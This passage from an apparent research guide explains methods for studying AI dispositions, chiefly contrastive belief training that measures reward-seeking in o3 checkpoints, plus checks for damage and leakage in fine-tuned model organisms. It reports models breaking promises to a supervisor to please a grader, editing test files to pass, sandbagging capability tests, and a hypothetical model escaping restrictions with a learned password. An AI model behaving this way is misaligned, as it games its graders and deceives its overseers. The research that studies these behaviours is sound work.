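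The dispatch setting is also narrow. The model must apply a complicated procedure to a table of figures, whereas OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which a later section discusses, concerns documents about the behaviour of AI systems themselves. A wrong answer in the dispatch setting may reflect a mistake in the procedure rather than a preference for profit. This matters most for the held-out rules, where a model could be disposed to follow the charter but fail to apply the tie-break by deferrals. An experimenter could ask the model to apply the charter to the same crews and explicitly tell it to ignore price. If it then chose correctly, its earlier choice of the cheapest crew would be better evidence about its motive.

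## Changing a model's beliefs to measure what it pursues

In the dispatch experiments, researchers planted a motive and then tested for it. Controlled documents can also help measure a motive that a model already has. The experimenter leaves the motive unchanged and changes a belief that affects how the model would act on it. Suppose a model tells customers about faulty heaters. It may be honest, or it may be pursuing a high score and expect the scorer to reward honesty. If it starts hiding faults after training on documents about a scorer that rewards sales, the second explanation becomes more likely.

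In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turn this idea into a measurement. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be the process that scores answers in training or on a test, or a monitor that checks the model in use. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

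Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" may do so out of habit, without representing a grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The main experiments use minor choices of coding style, which have no right answer. Suppose a user wants a Python function that picks out the names beginning with A from a list. The model can write a loop that adds each matching name to a new list, or a list comprehension, which does the same in one line. If documents teach the model that OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, and it then writes more of them, it may be trying to get a higher score from the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions.

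The team calls this problem belief transfer, and it spoiled their first attempts. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that an EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

Contrastive SDF avoids this by giving the model two beliefs that conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* (comprehensions) and that another authority *D*, such as users, prefers the alternative ¬*f* (loops). A second copy learns the reverse. In their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the grader gap as

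gap = *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*),

where *R* is the rate at which a copy uses *f*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. As with a matched control, any habit of writing comprehensions from earlier training cancels out.

For most of their results, the team use log-odds instead of percentages:

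Δ = log(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two rates. In the example, Δ is 1.39 − (−0.85) ≈ 2.23. Log-odds matter most when a model already uses one style nearly all the time and has little room to change. A rise from 90% to 98% is only 8 points but 1.69 in log-odds, whereas a rise from 50% to 58% is also 8 points but only 0.32.

The experiments use three style choices, including single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors, and four authorities: an automated OpenAI grader, the worldwide community of people who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that the model should have little reason to care about. For each combination of authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The team trained each copy of the model once on two of these sets, with equal numbers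 of documents and almost equal numbers of tokens. They left out the replay data and the document marker that Slocum and colleagues had used to stop models from mentioning implanted claims too often, because here the model needed to recall the claims without being asked.

### The trend during o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, including one with 100 short Python tasks and another with 133 exercises in a coding environment. Ten of the evaluations put the coding inside a scenario such as falsifying a compliance report, but the team scored only the style of the code. Each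 gap measured on a single evaluation is based on about 1,800 answers.

The average gap in the grader's favour across all 14 evaluations grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
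| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Exercises in a coding environment | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The trend is therefore clear on average but not on every kind of task. On the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank, and the team do not know why. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less.

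Each copy was trained once, so these probabilities cover only the sampling of answers, not variation between training runs. To estimate that variation, Højmark and colleagues trained a smaller model five times on different samples of the documents. Final comprehension rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, and the team used an earlier version of the training recipe, so the true variation could be larger. All four checkpoints also come from one reinforcement learning run, and another run might show a different trend.

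### Promises that depend on the grader

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to complete a coding task with a tool that requires special rights. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break it and complete the task. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts.

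| Belief | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

Sampling error is about ±7 points for the early gap and ±5 for the late one, so it can't explain the difference. The 9% is as informative as the 87%. In that condition the late checkpoint nearly always kept its promise, even though it had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished, so a tester who saw only this copy would have judged it honest.

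Both sets of documents also had the unintended effect of making the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. The team suspect that so much text about honesty made promises more salient, regardless of which authority wanted them kept. The gap between the two copies excludes this effect only if it is equally strong in both.

The promise test is also a near test, because the documents describe agents that face a similar obstacle and state whether they are rewarded for secretly getting round it. In a second test, the model suffers some loss unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, so recall of one kind of scenario probably does not fully explain the result. For honesty, however, the team report results only for the grader against the leadership. Without a comparison such as users against the leadership,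 it is less certain that the change is specific to the grader.

### Checking the method on models with known motives

Nobody knows o3's true motives, so the team first tested the method on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular property. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On the short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

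The version trained to please users did worse on the other three evaluations, where it slightly favoured the grader, though less than the original model did. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, which had to overcome gpt-oss-120b's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, since the gap shrank when they used more varied training data. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the method remains less well tested for models whose main goal is to please users.

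Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that the team had not trained. Both had gone through reinforcement learning on coding tasks graded by software tests, and had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, with about 1,000 answers per copy.

| Model | Before learning to reward hack | After |
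|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's researchers separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took up reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the larger rise. The models did not learn the connection from the documents, which never mention editing test files. This is good evidence that training on one kind of exploit made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to its beliefs about graders in general, at least in short coding tasks.

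Training on the documents may also have weakened the trait the team were trying to measure. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited test files only 2% of the time, the same as the ordinary model. It still passed an impossible test more often than the ordinary model did (39% against 16%), usually by writing a special case into its program. The team take this as a sign that it remained a reward hacker, which seems fair, but its behaviour had clearly changed.

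### Three rival explanations

A small gap may mean that the model does not try to satisfy the grader, or that it never learned the belief. Direct questions mostly rule out the second explanation for o3. All four checkpoints almost always recalled the grader's preference. They also recalled the other authority's preference at high rates, which did not change systematically during training.

A model that can answer a question about a belief may not recall that belief while coding. Later checkpoints mentioned what they had learned from the documents more often in their written reasoning. Among the longest answers on the ten added evaluations, the share that mentioned it rose from about 1% to 11%. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled at least one preference correctly and confused none. The average gap still grew, but on the added evaluations this filter discarded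 about 99% of the early checkpoint's answers.

More seriously, the models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned any authority except the grader. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership likes double ones. If a model recalls only one of the preferences, it isn't knowingly choosing between them. It might assume that the leadership agrees with the grader, which would make belief transfer a possible explanation again.

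This uneven recall could be a sign of reward-seeking, because what a model recalls seems to depend on what it pursues. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership named the EU law's preference correctly every time after training on the EU documents alone, but only 27% of the time when it had also learned a conflicting preference of the leadership. An experimenter could reduce the uncertainty by analysing only answers that mention both preferences, if there are enough of them.

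The model might also obey any norm it has learned, whatever the source. If it gave every authority equal weight, the two conflicting preferences would balance and the gap would be zero. The small changes in pairs without the grader also suggest that o3 did not simply become more obedient to everyone. But if the early checkpoint already leaned slightly towards the grader, a general increase in how strongly it applied the documents would enlarge that lean, while gaps near zero would stay near zero. Training two more copies in which both authorities agree, one on *f* and the other on ¬*f*, would measure the general increase separately. The published results for the reward hackers include no pairs without the grader, so this explanation is harder to rule out for them.

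Finally, the documents could teach the behaviour along with the belief. The team wrote and checked the descriptions of each world to keep them focused on what authorities reward, not on how AI models respond. But in one published document, a software engineer rewrites a colleague's functions as comprehensions because the graders reward them, and tells their own team to do the same. A model could learn from this that good programmers adapt to the grader. Documents about the other authorities also contain instructions and examples of code, so the imbalance between the two sets may be small. It would also be the same for every checkpoint, so it could explain the trend only if later checkpoints learned more from such examples. A direct test, based on the dispatch experiments, would be to remove the worked examples and measure how much of the gap remains.

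### Documents or statements in the prompt

Stating the two preferences in the prompt would take much less work, but Højmark and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on it. The model may not believe a prompt that says OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

They tried the less resource-intensive method on the short Python tasks. The prompt had to include an instruction to consider each authority's preferences, since the models otherwise tended to ignore them. When another instruction told a model to please one authority above all, the method reliably detected that priority. It also showed that both the early and late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but not that the late one did so more strongly. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users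 rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and the leadership went from 50 to 48. With the preferences in either of the other two parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

The team conclude that the late checkpoint's reasoning about being tested distorted the results. Their argument is partly circular, because they expected reward-seeking to rise during reinforcement learning and treat the fact that only documents showed this rise as evidence for documents over prompts. If the expectation is wrong, documents may be the misleading method. It was also rare for the o3 checkpoints to explicitly recognise the test and then go against the grader. The late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps even if it had not reasoned about being tested.

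A result for GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence against using prompts, because it does not depend on that expectation. The team added a short label to the user's message, mentioning a "subtle bug", to make the model think about the evaluation. Its gaps changed from 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to 9 and 5 points against the grader. Since one added line reversed the result, this measure of motive is not reliable, at least for this model.

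This does not show that documents are reliable. The team searched about 80,000 answers from models trained on documents for signs that the model doubted its new beliefs, and found one. But such a search can find only doubts that the model writes down, and future models may more easily notice that the beliefs are false. A fair comparison would apply both methods to models whose ranking is known independently, such as Redwood's reward hackers and their unmodified versions. A follow-up post by members of the team, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, suggests building model organisms in which experimenters can vary a motive's strength in small steps.

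### What the method can establish without the original data

Contrastive SDF requires no knowledge of the model's earlier training, because both copies share it. If the controls hold, the gap shows that a belief about the grader affects what this model does on these tasks, but not how the model came to be that way. Comparing checkpoints narrows the cause to the training between them, but OpenAI has not published the tasks and graders from that period. Some of them may have rewarded a particular coding style, which would make the documents about graders easier to believe. When the team asked the checkpoints to rate the documents for realism, the late one gave slightly lower scores for all four authorities. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because a model's rating of a document may not predict how much it learns from it.

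The measurements come from copies of the model that have had further training, so they may not describe the original. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives the example of a model that learns its developer's password from documents and then uses it to break out of its restrictions. If the documents came after safety training, training on them may have undone some of that safety training, so the escape would be weak evidence about the original model. The post suggests using OLMo to test whether it matters if the documents come during pretraining or after post-training. It also recommends comparing the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated prompts to look for differences that the new belief cannot explain.

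Such differences can be hard to predict. In another experiment, to see whether Kimi K2.5 would underperform on purpose, the team taught it that scoring too well on a test of its abilities would lead its developers to remove them. It sometimes did underperform, but its reasoning showed that in some cases it believed the removal had already happened and was playing the part of a less able model. Its lower score was therefore poor evidence that it wanted to protect its abilities.

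A grader gap also doesn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue some other goal later. The post proposes separating these motives by instead changing the model's belief about whether the grader can affect its ability to reach its long-term goals. A model that values approval for itself should keep pleasing a powerless grader, while one that uses approval as a means should lose interest. This is only a proposal so far, and an experimenter would have to guess the model's long-term goal before writing the documents.

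## Checking whether the training procedure distorted the result

Training an existing model further can change more than the experimenter intended. Forty thousand documents about one subject are much narrower than an ordinary assistant's training data. The model may repeat the documents where they are irrelevant, or it may get worse at tasks in general.

Both side effects can give a false result on a far test. In the earlier worked example, the trained model was honest on 61% of the loan applications and its control on 21%. Suppose instead that the training had no effect on honesty, but the model recites a passage about truthful shop assistants in 15% of its answers and the judge marks all of these as honest. The model would score 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33, so recital alone would make it appear 12 percentage points more honest than its control.

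Damage can instead make the effect look smaller than it is. If the 61% is genuine but damage makes 30% of the answers unusable, and the judge counts those as dishonest, the score falls to 0.7 × 0.61 ≈ 0.43 and the effect from 40 points to 22. The score on the near test may fall less, because its items resemble the text the model was just trained on. Damage can therefore look like memorisation, which also produces a strong near effect and a weak far one.

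### General damage

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, describes tests of three published collections of model organisms. One collection gives models a character, such as poetic or loving. Another consists of models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. The third, released in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation.

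The tests covered general knowledge (with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam), how well models followed precise instructions, and how often they refused harmless requests. They also measured how well each model predicted a million tokens of web text and how coherent its preferences were on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models kept their MMLU scores, but they followed instructions considerably less well than their originals and predicted web text worse. Almost all had much less coherent preferences. No model stayed close to its original on every measure, and an experimenter who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the change.

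Some models also stopped using their reasoning block properly. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from AuditBench, trained to defer to users, used the block correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%. In the other cases it filled the block with junk tokens or left out the markers around it. When the testers forced the block open, the model still seemed able to reason in it, which suggests that training had disrupted the format but not the ability. On a test that needs reasoning and is far from the training data, however, the model would just have looked less capable or less principled.

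The replies beneath the post weaken parts of this evidence. One of AuditBench's developers explained that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format without reasoning markers, which probably caused the failure. The team had hardly used these models, and its main results came from Llama. Another reader had seen the same kind of training badly damage reasoning in a larger Qwen model. Some of that reader's LoRA runs came out strange and others completely normal. Experimenters should therefore train models in the format the tests will use, and check each run separately.

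In a third reply, a reader argued that the training was meant to produce several of the declines. A model trained to be poetic will be worse at following exact instructions, and one trained to be very good will refuse a little more. MMLU fell noticeably only in models with characters like these. The reader doubted that predicting web text is a fair test of an assistant, but thought the loss of coherent preferences might be real. The reader was also surprised that a Llama model trained towards goodness got worse at following instructions.

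These objections are mostly sound, and the note's design cannot address them. Arcadia Alignment compared each model with the one it started from, without a control that had received the same amount of training on unrelated text. The falls could come from the trait, from the particular text, or from further training of any kind. A matched control would isolate the effect of further training. To distinguish the trait's effect from damage to the model, the experimenter can use instructions unrelated to the trait, such as asking a flattering model to sort a list of dates.

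How much damage is acceptable also depends on the model's purpose. Ward's *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models built as a worst case, to stress-test safety techniques, from those meant to show that a failure could arise in realistic training. Some damage is acceptable in a worst-case model but not in a model used to test dispositions, because the far test relies on the model's general competence.

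A more direct check is to ask the model which option common-sense morality favours, or what its developers would want. *alignment drift notes*, a researcher's working notes for newcomers to such experiments, recommends this check and treats a steady MMLU score as necessary but not sufficient. If the model still answers correctly but chooses differently, its tendencies have changed. If it no longer answers correctly, damage may have caused the change in its choices. The experimenter should word the question identically for the trained model and the control.

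To prevent damage, the notes also suggest using a reasonably large model, varied training data, and a modest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of about 0.00002. That learning rate does not guarantee that training will avoid damage, since Sheshadri and colleagues used the same rate to teach their models the hidden behaviours.

### Leaked training text

Sheshadri and colleagues gave a model a hidden behaviour by training it on 40,000 documents they had written. The documents reported evaluations in which PRISM-4, an invented AI system from an invented company called Nexus Research, showed the behaviour. When a system prompt told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour, the model acted as the documents described.

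Arcadia Alignment ran the document-trained Qwen models without that system prompt and collected 18,584 completions, 15.2% of which mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the model trained to flatter replied that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating, including its personalised praise. The testers sampled 300 of these mentions and judged that 41% were irrelevant to the prompt, which had nothing to do with AI, technology or the model's identity. About half of these also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact.

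Multiplying the rates gives a more cautious estimate, that roughly 6% of all completions mentioned the invented names for no reason and about 3% also revealed the behaviour. The rate on ordinary requests could be lower, because some of the published prompts are fragments, such as "Imagine a world", that a model could continue in almost any way. The developer's reply about reasoning is a reason not to assume that the Llama models leak as often, but it does not explain the leaks.

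AuditBench provides some evidence on the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess their hidden behaviours, then measured how easily an investigating AI agent could discover each one. With a tool that had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside any conversation, the agent succeeded in 87% or 83% of its runs on models trained on documents, depending on how the team had discouraged confession. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on example conversations. A model would be most likely to recite its training documents when continuing raw text, so recitation may explain part of the gap. But documents also describe the behaviour in words, which conversations do not, and a model could draw on that description without reciting anything.

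A model that can describe its behaviour in settings far from the training text poses a problem for a test of generalisation, because a judge who reads only the answer may mistake the description for the behaviour. Tests in which the model has to act are safer. For example, if the model fills in the income box on a loan form, the experimenter can score the number and ignore whatever the model writes about honest assistants.

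An experimenter can make leaks easier to find by giving the shops and characters in the training stories names that occur nowhere else, then searching for those names in answers to unrelated prompts. This misses leaks that carry over a plot or a phrase without a name, so a second judge should compare a sample of answers with the documents. Leaks may be more common on some kinds of question, so discarding the leaked answers could skew the sample. The experimenter should instead score the far test twice, counting the leaked answers first as honest and then as dishonest. In the invented example above, the two scores would be 33% and 18%. The control's 21% lies between them, so the test would provide no evidence of a disposition.

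Mixing in ordinary text seems to reduce leakage. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) recount that models with implanted false facts sometimes mentioned them in conversations only slightly related to the subject. When Slocum trained new models on a mixture of the documents and generic text, they still believed the facts but seemed to bring them up less. This evidence is anecdotal, with no published rates, but it explains why the SDF procedure described earlier includes replay data, and it suggests caution about experiments that omit it, such as those by Højmark and colleagues.

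### A constant trace of the training subject

Cloud and Slocum also mention that two colleagues had decoded the activations of such models into words and found the false facts there before anyone had asked a relevant question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues later measured this in 33 model organisms, built on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

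They ran each model and its original on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each position *j*:

*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *h*ⱼ before fine-tuning)

Decoding *δ* into words gave terms from the training subject, even though the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the terms included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added a multiple of *δ* to a model's activations while it was writing, the model produced text much like its training data, even when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

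An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them, which could send 50 prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original, did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them slightly better by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the lean by replacing part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's:

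*h*′ = *h*(after) − *P*(*h*(after) − *h*(before)),

where *P* keeps only the component in the direction of *δ*. Three models then became worse at predicting their training documents, as the explanation requires. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary web text. For the third, a Gemma model, the result on web text was unclear, because replacing activations in almost any direction disrupted it.

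Nobody has shown that such a trace changes the outcome of a test of dispositions, but it plausibly could. A model that constantly leans towards the subject of honesty is rather like a model whose every prompt begins with a remark about honesty. It might be honest about the loan because the subject is always active, and stop being honest once later training on varied material has weakened the lean. The experimenter could check this by giving the far test with *δ* present, with *δ* removed, and, as a comparison, with a randomly chosen difference in activations removed. If honesty falls only when *δ* is removed, the far result depends on the trace. Even then, the interpretation would be uncertain, because part of a real disposition might lie in the same direction.

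Narrow fine-tuning can also make a trait look weaker than realistic training would. Cloud and Slocum suspect that what a model learns this way is more fragile, or less likely to survive a change of context. In a reply, a researcher who had worked on a study of password-locked models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, described a small comparison of fine-tuning with training from scratch. The behaviour was more fragile after fine-tuning. The researcher guessed that the study had therefore underestimated, by a factor of 2 to 10, how many examples it takes to remove such a behaviour. When a trait appears only weakly in tests far from the training data, a useful check is to spread the same documents through a broader training mix and repeat the test.

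### The same trait from different recipes

Most of this work uses only one or two training methods to produce each trait. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how much the choice of method matters. They trained 61 models with three harmless traits: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes when food comes up, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The base models were OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

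The researchers used seven training methods. Three further trained a finished assistant on synthetic documents, example conversations, or pairs of better and worse answers, and three more did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, which they call integrated training, they repeated OLMo's preference training with part of the data altered, to approximate what that data would have looked like if it had always been consistent with the trait. They could do this because OLMo's data is public.

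They also trained 96 student models, each of which learned a trait only from the answers of a teacher model that had it. Most of the teachers were among the 61 trained models, and the rest were only prompted to show the trait. Teacher and student always came from different model families, to avoid subliminal learning.

A stronger trait is easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the quantity of data until models with the same trait showed it about equally often. For example, OLMo models favoured Italian food in 9% to 15% of relevant answers, up from 3% before training. The comparison depends on this control, which most such studies lack. The researchers then used four interpretability tools to look for the trait in the models' activations on other subjects. The table gives average results for activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe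 another model's activations in words.

| How the model acquired the trait | Trait correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Learning from another trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Learning from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Learning from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from a model with added preference training | 6.0% |
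| Learning from a model with integrated training | 4.8% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for every trait with the oracles and with steering, which adds activation differences as Minder and colleagues did. With the logit lens, a tool that translates activations directly into words, however, the Italian preference was comparatively easy to read in the integrated model. There were few other consistent patterns, and the ranking of methods changed with the trait, the tool and the base model. For submarines, models trained on generated examples were harder to read than models trained on examples adapted from existing data.

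The two studies got different results from mixing in unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that even one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons using the oracles. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the trait substantially harder to read in two, easier in two, and made no real difference in four. This may be because only the later study kept the trait equally strong. In the earlier one, belief in the false facts sometimes fell along with the trace, most clearly in a Llama model, so part of the apparent benefit may have come from a weaker belief. The studies also used different models and measures. Unrelated text is still worth including, but an experimenter can't assume it has removed the distortion.

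The low rate of leakage in these models is more encouraging. On 1,000 general prompts, the trained models in the main results showed their trait 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1%. This rate can't be compared directly with the 15.2% for the AuditBench models, because Szablewski and colleagues counted the trait itself, while Arcadia Alignment counted invented names. Szablewski and colleagues also tried to keep each trait out of unrelated answers, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, they had to leave out the document-trained submarine models, because another language model could guess the trait too easily from ordinary answers.

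The study shows that two models can behave almost identically on one set of prompts and differ greatly inside. This undermines any use of an interpretability tool, such as the truth probes described earlier, as evidence about a disposition if the model comes from a single training recipe. The study does not show that a trait which is hard to read is more general, because it tested behaviour only on prompts that should bring out the trait and prompts that should not, with none at intermediate distances.

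Experimenters can use the same matching for behaviour. To compare documents with conversations as ways of teaching honesty, they could adjust both methods until the models score equally on the near test, then compare the far scores. A difference would reflect how each method generalises, not just how strongly it was applied.

Szablewski and colleagues also repeated the cake experiment with three different orders of the training data, and readability hardly changed. However, the false facts about cakes were difficult to read in nearly all the models, which left less room for variation. The team lacked the resources to repeat the experiments on the other traits. The models are also too small for traits such as deception.

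### A checklist

1. **Matched control on unrelated text.** Give the control the same number of tokens and the same training settings, and apply every check below to both models. If both get worse at following instructions, further training is the likely cause. If only the treated model does, its text is. The control also shows whether the test is balanced enough to detect an effect, as in the dispatch experiments.

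2. **General benchmarks.** Test knowledge and instruction-following before and after training, in the format of the far test, with written reasoning if that test allows it. Ask separately which answer is the honest one. Arcadia Alignment warn against tuning a model until such scores look good, because it could still behave unnaturally in ways they do not measure.

3. **Unprompted sampling.** Collect answers to empty, open-ended and unrelated prompts, without the system prompt used in the experiment, and search them for names and phrases from the documents. *alignment drift notes* offers a rule of thumb for checking test items: if *X* of them are all sound, the share of bad ones is probably at most 1/*X*. The usual 95% limit is about 3/*X*, so 300 clean answers rule out a leak rate above roughly 1%.

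4. **Several seeds.** Repeat the whole procedure, including the document stage, and report each run's damage and leakage next to its far score. A single broken run can then explain an outlier that would otherwise look like a failure to generalise.

5. **Easy cases fixed in advance.** Before training, write items that any working model should get right, such as a loan form where the true income is printed in the prompt and is high enough to get the loan. A model that fails these is damaged or has misunderstood the task, and its other far results say little about honesty. Read some of the successful answers as well, since the Python 4 models passed many problems by working around the rules they were supposed to use.

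## Judging whether a result holds for frontier models

An experiment that passes every item on this checklist still describes only the models in it. External validity is how far a result holds for models and conditions outside the experiment, and how much of it experimenters need depends on what they want to claim.

### Existence, mechanism and frequency

The easiest claim to support is that an effect can occur, because one well-controlled case is enough. The stories that Tice and colleagues wrote changed which actions their 6.9-billion-parameter models chose, so text about AI can change a model's choices. If a larger model doesn't respond to the same stories, that limits how widely the claim applies but doesn't refute it.

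A claim about mechanism is an explanation of why an effect occurs, for example that models imitate the AI characters in their training data. To test it, the experimenter changes the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same. If models imitate these characters, training on stories about badly behaved AIs should make the models' behaviour worse. If those stories improve behaviour as much as stories about well-behaved AIs do, something other than imitation is responsible. A mechanism found in a small model may also exist in a large one, but other influences may outweigh it there.

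Claims about frequency concern how often a deployed model shows the behaviour. Divide all the model's use into kinds of situation *s*. The overall frequency is then

*F* = Σ *q*(*s*) *r*(*s*),

where *q*(*s*) is the share of use that falls into situation *s*, and *r*(*s*) is the rate at which the deployed model shows the behaviour in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model hides a fault in 30% of tests where a sale depends on it, and that such situations make up one conversation in 10,000. If the behaviour occurs nowhere else, *F* is 3 conversations in 100,000.

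A controlled experiment measures *r* for its own model, usually in situations chosen to tempt it, and doesn't measure *q*. Frequency claims therefore need the most external validity, because the result has to hold for a different model, after different training, and across situations the experimenter never sampled. If the tempting situations were a hundred times rarer than the experimenter assumed, the estimate of *F* would be a hundred times too high, but it would still be true that the effect can occur.

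Records of real use would help estimate both quantities. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that prompts written for testing can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and recommend also studying how models behave in real use. Developers hold most of the evidence about real use, so outsiders can seldom estimate frequencies on their own.

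### OpenAI's experiment with the same documents

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers led by Tomek Korbak tested whether the documents from Tice and colleagues would work on a commercial developer's model. They used a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the aligned action, and another on 230,000 documents in which it chooses the misaligned one. They mixed no replay data into either set. A third copy skipped this stage.

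The researchers then trained all three copies with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The three finished models scored about the same on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so the documents had not noticeably damaged their general abilities.

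On the two-option questions from the original study, the aligned copy scored best and the misaligned copy worst, as expected. All three copies scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly further from the documents. The post's summary says that the harm from the misaligned documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, but the detailed results show that the misaligned copy's scores first rose and then fell again as reinforcement learning continued.

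The researchers then ran seven chat evaluations. One used anonymised real ChatGPT conversations, selected because they tended to produce deceptive replies. Others tested compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, willingness to remove safety checks, and blackmail. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned version did better on blackmail, and the misaligned version on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being.

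The agentic evaluations tested for secret rule-breaking and included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned copy did best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. The three copies' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

Two comparisons help to interpret these results. Let *A*, *M* and *N* be the alignment scores of the copies trained on aligned documents, misaligned documents and no documents. The effect of how the AI behaves in the documents is *A* − *M*, and the effect of receiving documents about AI behaviour at all is

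(*A* + *M*) / 2 − *N*.

In the chat tests, the first showed no consistent direction, while the second was zero or positive throughout. Imitation of the characters cannot explain that pattern. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. They concede they have no good explanation of why misaligned documents sometimes worked better. The third copy was also trained on 340 million fewer tokens, so showing that the subject of the documents mattered would require a fourth copy trained on unrelated text.

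With one run per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

### Explanations that OpenAI did not test

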